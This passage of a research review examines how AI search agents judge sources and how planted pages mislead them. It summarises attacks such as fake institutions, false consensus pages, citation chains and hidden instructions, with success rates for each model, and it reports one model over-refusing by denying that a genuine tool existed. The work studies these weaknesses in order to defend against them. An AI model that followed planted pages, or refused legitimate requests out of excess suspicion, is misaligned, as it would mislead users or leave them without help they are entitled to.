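loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

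D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The larger term penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice, and the smaller term keeps its other answers close to the teacher's.

The student model was trained with newspapers and private people as sources, then tested with government agencies and social media users and a prompt to consider credibility. The effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. When the repeated table had no source, the effect fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points, and the student kept 72.5% of the teacher's preference for government.

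The result is promising but narrow. This model had preferred government sources to social media by only 3.4 points, so the method had little preference to protect there. The method also preserves whatever ranking a model starts with, including a bad one. The repeated tables were exact copies, which software could delete, whereas people who copy a claim on the web often reword it. The models also had to answer without reasoning first.

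### Real names on identical text

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, mostly small ones such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4, using the names of real sources. The researchers gave the models two stories with the same meaning, attributed to different news outlets, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with academic papers and online shops. The larger models had strong preferences and largely agreed with each other.

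These preferences varied sensibly with the topic. Models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health, but only 19% for computer vision. They chose Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. This seems to fit Wilson's idea that authority holds only within some sphere.

Models can also extend a source's authority too far. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, invented a village with two forecasters, one who had predicted the river level correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and one who had been right in only 10. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave the better forecaster about as large an advantage on claims about unrelated natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens caused a fever, as on new river forecasts. It is odd for a river forecasting record to count as much for fevers as for rivers, though it may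 be some sign of general care. When the forecasters blamed spirits instead, their records made almost no difference.

Choosing by name is reasonable when two texts are equivalent, because only the name separates them. Khan and colleagues therefore also tested the models on real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same news. Even though these articles differed, swapping the outlets' names between them clearly changed which ones the models picked. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes made them favour left-leaning and centrist outlets more. Nobody had rated the articles, so it isn't clear how often the models passed over a better one.

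### Choosing among real search results

Song, Park and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Source Preference in the Wild*. They had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web to answer 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. A separate model, which couldn't see the web addresses or site names, checked which of the user's requirements each result met.

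Song and colleagues compared results from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position. From these comparisons they estimated a rating, β, for each site, with the average site at 0, and turned it into a preference score:

τ = (exp(β) − 1) / (exp(β) + 1 + ν × exp(β/2))

The number ν accounts for ties, in which the agent selects both results or neither. A score of 0.10 means the agent would select a site's results 10 percentage points more often than the average site's.

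Every model favoured some sites and avoided others. All 12 preferred Walmart, by 11 to 25 points, but only two preferred Target, which is also a general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

The researchers then paired results so that one met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases in which the agent selected only one of the two. The typical model selected the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site. It selected the worse result 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both results came from sites it neither preferred nor avoided.

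These figures probably overstate the effect of the name. Song and colleagues decided which sites were preferred from the same runs, and a preferred site's results may be better in ways that the list of requirements missed, such as a clearer description. Two further tests changed only the source information:

- They hid the web addresses and site names, then restored them. On average, restoring them raised the scores of preferred sites by 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9.
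- They took two results that met the same requirements and swapped their sources. A product was 19 to 65 points more likely to be chosen when it carried the preferred site's name. For papers the increase was 9 to 21 points. For hotels it was 2.5 to 24 points, and in three models it could have been chance.

The swap probably had larger effects because the agent was choosing between just two similar results, where even a slight preference can determine the choice.

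Training can create such preferences. Song and colleagues invented shops with names like Kelto and Varnis and trained three small models on pairs of better and worse choices. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when both shops' products were equally good. When each shop had the better product half the time, the models chose evenly between them. Training on balanced pairs also removed an existing preference for Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress. The study shows how a preference can arise, but not how the preferences in commercial models arose.

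Names also seem to matter more when a page leaves something out. When users asked for a product within a certain price but the product descriptions didn't list prices, the models tended to assume that the preferred shop was cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products made five models choose the preferred shop's product 3 to 28 points less often. Telling the models that the web address had nothing to do with the price barely helped. An agent that can read only a snippet of a page may therefore rely more on the site's name.

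### Stated and acted-on credibility

Asking a model which source is more credible is a poor way to predict which one its answer will follow. Wan and colleagues had models rate from 1 to 5 how convincing each passage was, and the ratings did little to predict which passages the models' answers agreed with. Schuster and colleagues asked models about pairs of sources. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour but significantly stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Mini favoured accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but in practice gave more weight to accounts with more followers.

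One likely reason is that a direct question gives the model only the sources to compare. In an ordinary task, it also has the text, the order of the pages and its own earlier answer, so its knowledge of the sources may have little influence.

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) distinguished knowing about a source from using that knowledge. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a real news site had given a particular figure and asked again. How far the models changed their answers had almost no correlation with the site's reliability (0.03, where 1 would be perfect). Larger models were no better at this, and neither were newer ones, the latest of which was GPT-5.

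In another condition, the models rated each site's reliability before answering again. Their ratings correlated at 0.41 with an index built from several expert rating systems, so they were moderately accurate. The models' changes of answer correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.09 with the index. So the models rated some sites inaccurately, and they often changed their answers in ways that didn't match their ratings.

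Newer models vary enormously in how much they act on what they know. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote scenarios in which two observers disagree. One observer's earlier reports had been right 7 times out of 8, and the other's 4 times out of 8. The researchers swapped these records and measured how often the model's choice changed with them:

effect of record = share choosing B when B's observer has the better record − share choosing B when A's observer does

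In a separate request, they asked the model which observer had the better record.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of record (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

If one of the two answers must be right and the records are a fair guide to accuracy, the odds that the observer with the better record is right are (7/8 × 4/8) to (1/8 × 4/8), or 7 to 1. A model with no other information should therefore always side with that observer, as GPT-6 Sol did. Qwen3.8-27B could identify the better record almost every time but did not use it.

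Prompts can get models to use this knowledge. Zhang, Jiang and Lu restated the relevant facts at the end of the input for two other Qwen models, which raised the effect of the record from 1.0 to 25.6 points in one and from 4.6 to 13.6 in the other. When they organised the facts and added a rule for weighing them, the effect reached about 65 points in both. This worked much better than Khan's instruction to be unbiased, perhaps because it told the models what to do with the evidence. But a web page doesn't come with a record of how often its author has been right, so an agent would have to find one.

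Models can also misuse a figure for how often a source is right. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer from a source that the prompt described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. A Gemma model adopted the answer in 1.3% of cases when the source was described as 20% accurate and in 58.6% when it was described as 90% accurate, while a Qwen model adopted it in 26% to 28% of cases at all three levels. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two reasoning models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt described the predictor as right 0% of the time, which should have ruled that answer out.

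A source can also seem credible because of how it describes its methods. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, had six models read a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the rest and sometimes reported an impossibly precise result, such as a survey of 2,400 people with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points. The true margin would be nearly 2 points. The researchers measured the source's influence as:

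influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (this source's estimate − average of the others)

Claude Opus 4.5 detected this error every time when it reviewed the claim alone. In the conversations, it moved 67% of the way towards the source when the statistics were impossible and 68% when they were valid. GPT-5.4 moved 48% and 58%, respectively. Some models identified the problem in their reasoning but still gave the source a lot of weight.

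Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for, and concluded that this produced only blanket scepticism. That conclusion seems too strong for GPT-5.4, whose trust in the impossible statistics fell by 22 points and in the valid ones by only 4. However, writing such a checklist requires knowing the errors in advance.

A source's reputation can also raise a model's confidence without reliably making it more accurate. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o evidence that contained the right answer. The models reported more confidence when the evidence came from a reputable source than when it came from an anonymous post or an individual, but they weren't reliably more accurate.

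### Fame, labels and forged names

Models do weigh sources, but they partly favor famous and familiar names. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, a news site's popularity had about twice as much effect as its reliability, although both effects were tiny. The researchers suspect that models learn to use popularity as a shortcut for trustworthiness. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the sites agents cite rank higher on Tranco, a list of popular websites, than the search results the agents choose from. The paper calls the cited sites more authoritative, though Tranco ranks sites only by popularity.

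Signs of fame also affect models inconsistently. Khan and colleagues found that some models preferred sources with more followers and others preferred those with fewer. Models could also respond differently to an outlet's age than to its founding year, though both give the same information. They responded more consistently to the h5-index, which measures how often researchers cite a journal's recent papers.

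A label saying who wrote a document can affect whether a model cites it, even when the label is false. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, gave GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral ten documents per question, labelled as written by a human or by an AI, and asked for answers with citations. In one test, an AI had rewritten the document that contained the answer. GPT-4 cited that document for 64.6% of questions when the labels were true, and for 72.2% when the labels were swapped so that it appeared to be human-written. The share of correct answers hardly changed (74.0% and 74.2%), so the labels affected GPT-4's citations more than its answers.

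Names are just as easy to invent. Every government agency and newspaper in Schuster's experiment was made up, and the models could not check whether any of them existed. They favoured these sources because the names sounded official. Anyone can start a website and call it a herald or an institute. The people behind pink slime sites have done this, and Liu's team invented an institute for its Cactus Gravity Protocol articles.

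Models can also fail to recognise a real source. In tests by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it saw the full name but only 53% when it saw the organisation's real handle on X, @apfactcheck. The models recognised names better when the names looked like the familiar brand, so an impostor with a more obvious handle might be more convincing than the real account. Khan and colleagues warn about this kind of impersonation but didn't test it.

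A web address is harder to forge than a name, because a blogger can write "Mayo Clinic" in her title but can't publish at mayoclinic.org. When Song and colleagues restored the source information they had hidden, the address alone accounted for over 80% of the change in nine of 11 models. This is somewhat reassuring, but they never showed the models names without addresses, so a name in the text might have had a similar effect.

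An agent can also look for the source a page names. *DeepStress* (2026) reports that some agents, including GPT-based ones, name a particular site in their queries more often when the documents they have found look untrustworthy. For example, an agent that reads on a blog that Mayo Clinic advises against drinking water with meals could search Mayo Clinic's site, where it would find no such advice.

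## How copied claims pass for independent agreement

An agent that can't judge one blog may look for others that agree with it. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that drinking water with meals hinders digestion, and then finds three blogs that say so. Suppose also that a blog is three times as likely to make this claim if it is true as if it is false. If the bloggers reached their conclusions separately, the agent can multiply the three pieces of evidence:

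odds after reading = 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. But if two of the bloggers copied the third, they would have repeated her claim whether or not it was true, so their posts add no evidence. The odds rise only to 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, a probability of 25%. The agent has read the same three posts in both cases, but in the second case it should still think the claim is probably false.

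Sources can also be partly independent. Suppose each of the other two bloggers copies the original post half the time and decides for herself the other half. When she decides for herself, she makes the claim 60% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false. Overall, she therefore agrees with the original post 80% of the time if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. Her agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.33, and the three posts together raise the probability to about 37%.

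A copied claim can add evidence if the person who copied it checked it first and would have disagreed if it were false. For example, an editor who phones a gastroenterologist before reprinting a post has done some independent checking, even if the text is identical.

### How to detect copying

Copying is common on the web, and much of it is innocent. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used software to search 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text, and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the collection and so missed many matches. Of 150 linked pairs labelled with an AI assistant's help, 52 were the same news agency story, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, and 22 were other syndicated articles. An agent that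 finds a story on five newspaper sites may therefore have found the work of one reporter.

Shared errors can reveal copying, just as similar text can. Two careful sites will often give the same right answer without any contact, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. *Integrating Conflicting Data* by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) uses this idea to detect copying. It is one of the best-known papers in truth discovery, the study of how to decide what is true when databases or websites disagree.

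A simplified example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose two sites each get 20% of questions wrong, and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If one site copies, it takes 80% of its answers from the other.

| What the two sites answer | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |
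| Different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

One shared error is about as strong a sign of copying as 20 shared right answers. Using this sign requires knowing which answers are wrong, which is what the software is meant to determine. Dong and her co-authors therefore estimate the true answers and the copying together. They first guess the true answers, use that guess to estimate which sources copy from which, give copied answers less weight, and repeat.

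The method suits sites that answer many of the same questions, such as shops listing the same books, but a search agent may see only one claim from each blog. Some wrong answers also sound more plausible than others, so several bloggers could independently decide that water slows digestion. If they all cited the same non-existent study, that would be much better evidence of copying.

When a page agrees with a model's memory, the two may not be independent, since the model may have learned the claim from similar blogs in training. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that twelve models adopted a wrong answer more readily when it was a mistake they tended to make anyway. Several agents don't provide independent checks either if they read the same pages. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*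 (2026), agents shared one feed, and acceptance of rumours stayed above 50% whether the agents voted or a judge with access to the original material reviewed the case.

### Faked agreement in search results

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when someone fakes agreement between sources. Their test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which supplements help with type 2 diabetes. For each question, they invented a product or service and tried to get the agent to recommend it. They saved real Google results and replaced one to three of them with pages promoting the invented product or service. Each of 13 models answered every question once with clean results and once under each of six attacks, for 308 cases per model. The success rates cover only the 264 cases with an attack.

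Three of the attacks rarely worked. Hidden commands succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average, hidden false facts in 2.4%, and a false claim that appeared only in the search snippet in 1.2%. The other three imitated the things people use to judge a source:

- **Fake institution:** a single page that appeared to come from an institution or an expert succeeded in 14.2% of cases.
- **False consensus:** three pages of different kinds, which recommended the product without mentioning each other, succeeded in 24.8%.
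- **Citation chain:** a page posing as an authority, a review that cited it, and a forum post that cited both succeeded in 37.2%.

The table gives success rates for seven of the models.

| Model | All six attacks | Fake institution | False consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
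| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The overall figures understate the danger of faked agreement because they include the three attacks that hardly ever worked. But Chen and colleagues also guaranteed that the planted pages appeared at the top of the first search's results. The risk on the open web depends on how often an attacker can get pages to rank that high.

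The models that resisted best seem to have done so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that the planted pages might be coordinated and answered from the remaining results. GPT-5.4 mini searched only 1.36 times per case, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on what it had learned in training. Infrequent searching can't be enough to protect a model by itself, because MiniMax M2.7 searched even less (1.27 times per case) and endorsed the invention in 17.4% of attacks.

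GPT-5.4 mini also wrote the planted pages and judged the answers, which could have biased the results. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with every judgment in a sample. When Opus rewrote some of the planted pages, at most one of GPT-5.4 mini's 308 results changed. But GPT-5.4 mini endorsed almost nothing to begin with, so the rewriting test doesn't show whether the other models would have reacted differently to pages that another model wrote.

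### Adding sources and repeating one

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted pages, using only Gemini 3 Flash. The false consensus attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the fake institution's page two or three times left its success rate roughly the same, so repetition seemed to affect this model's answers as little as position did.

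Three copies of one page presumably displaced as many genuine results as three different pages did, so the rise from 39% to 77% probably came from the apparent variety of sources. Gemini could reasonably have become more confident with each page if the pages had been independent, but it was wrong to assume they were without good evidence.

Schuster and colleagues, in contrast, found that models preferred a government source to a social media user's table, but reversed that preference when the same user's table appeared twice. Metales and colleagues ran experiments that help explain the difference. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, together with reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

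| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three reworded reports, three outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 62% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% | 100% |

Identical copies from different outlets strongly affected the two small open models, Llama and phi4. The copies had no statistically significant effect on either Gemini model, though Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost every claim after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim when the three reports were worded differently. Chen and colleagues found something similar with Gemini 3 Flash, while Schuster's team tested only open models, so the simplest explanation for their conflicting results is that the models differ.

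The number of apparent sources may also matter. Chen and colleagues repeated one source, and copies from a single outlet had no effect on Llama. But such copies did affect phi4 and the models in Schuster's experiment.

The tasks were different too. Schuster's models chose between two answers without reasoning first, and the researchers measured small changes in probability. Gemini 3 Flash read ten search results, and the judge recorded only whether it endorsed the product. With 44 questions, that test could easily miss a modest effect of repetition. Neither team ran the other's test, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

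SearchGEO's result applies only to repeats of one page shown to one model, so it doesn't show that repetition is harmless in general. Someone who wants to fool that model can have a language model write three different pages instead of posting the same one three times.

### Attacks that half succeed

An agent can be influenced by planted pages without recommending the product. To measure this, Chen and colleagues had a model score each answer from 0, for full agreement with a reference answer, to 1, for full agreement with the attacker. They then calculated:

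shift = score with planted pages − score with clean results

Among answers that didn't endorse the invention, the average shift was close to zero. But 15.0% of those in the citation chain attack shifted by at least 0.3, as did 8.8% in the false consensus attack and about 2.5% in the hidden and snippet attacks. The hidden and snippet attacks rarely had any effect, so 2.5% may be roughly how often answers change that much for unrelated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed an invention, but 8 of its 264 answers (3.0%) shifted by at least 0.3, close to that background rate.

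Asking a model to check its own answer may not reveal the problem. In the consumer technology cases, the models rated the credibility of their own answers, and GPT-5.4 mini rated the same answers without knowing about the attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' ratings were 0.31 higher than GPT-5.4 mini's when an attack had succeeded, compared with 0.05 higher when it had failed.

Chen and colleagues tried two changes to the agents' set-up on three of the more vulnerable models. In one, they used a defensive prompt to tell the agent to examine its sources, treat web pages as possibly hostile, and find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. In the other, they used the default configuration of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents.

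| Model | No defence | Defensive prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt helped all three models overall, but it didn't protect Gemini from citation chains, which succeeded in 68.2% of cases with the prompt and 65.9% without it. Telling an agent to find three independent sources is a weak defense when an attacker has supplied three pages that look independent.

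OpenClaw made two models safer and one slightly less safe. Its effect on Gemini was largest for the fake institution, whose success rate rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. Chen and colleagues didn't determine which part of OpenClaw caused this. They also had to tell the agents to search, because otherwise MiniMax searched in only 0.3% of cases under OpenClaw and Gemini in 29%. In ordinary use, OpenClaw might avoid many planted pages by not searching, but it would also miss the genuine ones.

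### Copies that hide the original source

Copies can mislead an agent even if it doesn't count each one as independent support, because they take up space in the results. If reworded versions of a blogger's claim fill the list, an agent may stop searching before it finds Mayo Clinic's page.

*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested this with questions that take several steps to answer from Wikipedia. Each search returned three passages, and the agent could search up to four times. The researchers added as many as eight passages that stated the same false answer in different words, without support. The index still contained the Wikipedia passage with the right answer. They used small open models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 family, and search agents that other teams had trained from such models.

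One false passage made the four main models switch to the false answer on 29% to 48% of the questions they had got right. With eight false passages, a wider group of models switched on 58% to 73% of such questions.

| Qwen2.5-7B on questions it had got right | One false passage | Eight false passages |
|---|---|---|
| Found the Wikipedia passage with the answer | 53% | 20% |
| Gave the false answer after finding it | 39% | 31% |
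| Gave the false answer without finding it | 52% | 70% |

Once the model had the Wikipedia passage, extra copies didn't make it more likely to give the false answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that copies work mainly by keeping that passage out of the search results. That is probably right for these agents, although the questions on which a model still found the passage may also have been easier. Eight copies also crowd out other sources more easily when a search returns three passages than when it returns ten.

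The way developers train search agents may encourage them to stop early. A common method rewards a right answer and gives nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission that the agent doesn't know, so guessing always pays. Yang and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1 for a right answer backed by the original passage, 0 for declining to answer, and −λ for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering is then worthwhile only when:

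p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

They set λ at 0.1, which makes answering worthwhile when the model has more than a 9% chance of being right. They also trained the model on examples of searching past the copies, and gave it a bonus for finding the original passage. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B switched to the false answer on 29% of questions it had got right, down from 59%, when there were eight false passages. Its overall accuracy rose from 5.5% to only 16.7%, so it remained unreliable.

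EchoNet, another benchmark, also sets one reliable source against several false ones. EchoNet's developer tested nine open models, according to Daily News' *EchoNet Benchmark Tests 9 Open LLMs on Spotting Misinformation in Agentic Search*. The models easily spotted isolated lies, but their average accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when a real source appeared among several fake pages making the same false claim. The fake pages never fooled GLM 5.2 or Qwen3.8, so the average doesn't show the large differences between models, as in SearchGEO. Daily News cites no paper and doesn't give the number of questions, so the 22-point figure is weaker evidence than the other experiments' results.

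### Removing copies before the model reads them

Software can try to group copies and show the model only one report from each group. Near-identical text is fairly easy to find, and the detector that Metales and colleagues used caught 92% of lightly edited reprints. But when three language models each rewrote the same 200 articles, it caught none of the rewrites. Removing near-duplicates didn't help in the Wikipedia experiment either, because Yang and colleagues had reworded the false passages.

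Metales and colleagues therefore tried a test based on what a report adds:

novelty = names, numbers and quotations that are only in the later report ÷ all those in the later report

A reporter who covers an event independently usually finds another witness or another figure, while a rewrite mostly keeps the original details. The test treats a report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. It caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4 and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. When phi4 was told to add invented details, the test still caught 74% of its rewrites. It caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on the same source, because journalists tend to add details of their own.

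The researchers then inserted true and false claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles. When they showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies, the share of false claims it accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites, and 34% for rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

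It is riskier to count the groups and accept any claim that has two. If an attacker publishes ten copies and the detector catches each with a probability of 92%, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57%

The copy that gets through looks like a second source, so the attacker gains by publishing more.

A copy detector also misses people who coordinate without copying each other. The three false consensus pages in SearchGEO, for example, had different formats and apparent authors and didn't cite each other, but the same people had planned them all. An agent would need to know who was behind the pages to find the connection.

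### Rejecting genuine sources

An agent that becomes too suspicious makes the opposite mistake. Chen and colleagues found an example when they asked about skills, which are add-ons that an AI agent can install to perform new tasks. A bad recommendation is more dangerous here because the answer may include a command that installs the attacker's software.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini received ten requests for OpenClaw skills. With clean search results, GPT-5.4 mini gave a useful answer every time. Claude never did, and in eight cases it denied that OpenClaw or a way to add skills to it was real. When three planted pages recommended each invented skill, Claude rejected all ten, while GPT-5.4 mini accepted all ten and supplied the exact installation command.

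A broader test covered skills for OpenClaw and two other agent systems, with 18 cases for each model. Claude accepted none of the invented skills, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 mini had endorsed invented products in under 1% of attacks, so a model's good record on one kind of recommendation is weak evidence about how it will do on another. GPT-5.4 mini may have done worse on skills because it could already name good password managers and diabetes treatments but had few established skills to recommend instead.

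Claude's suspicion depended on what the skill would do. When Chen and colleagues changed four of the requests so that the skill only read information, for example by summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight, Claude stopped denying that OpenClaw was real, but it still failed to give a useful answer in three of the four cases. Claude didn't reject genuine software in 11 further checks on another agent system and on ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be mostly specific to OpenClaw.

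Telling a model that reports are copies can make it reject too many claims. Metales and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that three identical reports were reprints of one news agency story. It then accepted none of the false claims, but also none of the true claims about invented people. Given a single report without this information, it had accepted 64% of false claims. The information should have made the three reports count as one, but Gemini rejected the claims altogether.

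## How people plant pages for agents to find

Chen and colleagues guaranteed their planted pages a place at the top of the search results, but on the open web an attacker has to get the pages there. Search poisoning means publishing or altering pages so that a search tool returns them and they mislead the reader. People were doing this long before search agents existed.

### From human searchers to AI answers

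AARP, an American organisation for older people, describes how criminals set up fake customer service sites and push them to the top of routine Google searches by buying adverts or manipulating the ranking algorithm. An investigation led by Michelle Couch-Friedman, a consumer advocate, found that scam rings often hack into government websites and create message boards that people can see only from search results. These pages have genuine government web addresses, so readers can't spot the scam by checking the address, which is one of the better checks they have.

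Scammers have since got their phone numbers into AI answers. According to Gizmodo, the AI security company Aurascape found the numbers in answers that Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews gave to people who wanted to contact a company. Aurascape benefits when people worry about such attacks, but the scam does seem well suited to AI answers, because someone who asks for a phone number expects one number and may see nothing to compare it with.

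### Three conditions for a successful attack

A planted page misleads a user only if it gets into the index, the search tool returns it for the user's query, and the agent then endorses it:

chance of success = P(indexed) × P(retrieved, if indexed) × P(endorsed, if retrieved)

Suppose a page has an 80% chance of being indexed, a 5% chance of being retrieved and a 50% chance of being endorsed. The attack then succeeds 2% of the time. Researchers who put the page directly into the model's context would report a success rate of 50%, which is correct for endorsement but 25 times the overall rate.

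Some evidence suggests that retrieval stops most old-fashioned search spam. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional attacks. Methods designed for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers. Netcraft doesn't give the starting rate, but if it was the remaining 0.22%, doubling would bring it to only 0.44%. An attacker who can publish thousands of pages cheaply may still find that worthwhile.

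### Rewriting pages for AI engines

Most people who try to influence AI answers are ordinary publishers and sellers. In *GEO*, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) called the practice of writing pages so that AI answers include or favour them "generative engine optimization". They found that changes such as adding statistics and citations could raise a page's visibility in an answer by up to 40%.

Their test gave the model five web pages for each question and measured how many words of the answer came from each one. It therefore measured how much the model used a page it already had, which is at most a partial measure of endorsement, because a model can discuss a page at length and disagree with it. This may be why adding references helped in this test but not in the experiment by Wan and colleagues, who measured which side of a question the model took.

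*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on more than 1,900 queries about products, news, debates and other subjects. Most had little effect. Moving a page higher in the context helped much more, and the gains from rewriting shrank as more competitors rewrote their pages. This test also began after retrieval. It measured how early the answer cited a page, while Aggarwal's team used a different measure, so the results don't directly contradict each other. An early citation is also only a weak sign of trust.

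Better rewriting may still work. *E-GEO* (2025) reports that software that repeatedly improved its own rewriting instructions did much better than hand-written rules at promoting products, and the same strategy worked across several AI engines. When the researchers added a short clause about flagging questionable content to the engine's prompt, the engine penalized open manipulation and the rewritten text became less manipulative.

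*Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out that these experiments, like most work on the subject, kept the set of retrieved pages fixed. The experiments therefore can't show whether a rewritten page would have been retrieved.

### Early attacks

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues (2024) designed false texts to match a question closely enough to be retrieved and to lead the model to a false answer. When they added five of these texts per question to a database of about 2.68 million, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. They put the texts straight into the database, so the experiment did not test whether an attacker could get them indexed.

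Nearly all of the 2.68 million texts were about something else, and the five planted texts competed only with those that matched the same question. If the search tool returns five texts, five planted ones could fill the model's entire context, so the size of the database provides little protection. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later reported an attack that used only one planted text per question and got better results than earlier attacks. That test also put the text directly into the database.

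Nestaas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, studied "preference manipulation", in which a seller adds text to a page to make a model favour the seller's product or disfavour a rival's. Their attacks worked on commercial AI search engines. In tests with plugins (add-ons that give a model new abilities), the attacks made models up to 7.2 times as likely to choose the promoted plugin as a similar competitor. The researchers measured endorsement once the model had the page. A real attacker would also need ordinary search optimisation to get the page retrieved.

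Preference manipulation relies mostly on injected instructions, whereas PoisonedRAG used false statements. Nestaas and colleagues also found that each seller has a reason to attack if its rivals do, but that all the products lose visibility as the technique spreads. Sellers could therefore end up worse off than if none of them had attacked.

These 2024 attacks worked against the models of that time, but their success rates are weak evidence of how well they would work against the models of late 2026.

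### One bad page among real results

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, gave 17 models 300 harmless requests covering five risks, including misinformation, advertising and hidden instructions. For each request, a language model wrote one unreliable page, and the researchers added it after five real search results. They then checked whether the agent's answer had the intended bad effect, so they measured only whether the agent endorsed the page.

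GPT-4.1 mini had the highest attack success rate, 90.5%, when software searched for the user's exact words and gave it the results. Its rate fell to 77.8% when it could run up to three searches of its own, and to 57.4% in a "deep research" set-up that split the request into several queries and reviewed what it had found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, when it ran its own searches. Misinformation was the most effective kind of attack on average, while hidden instructions were among the least effective. GPT-5 never followed hidden instructions when it ran its own searches.

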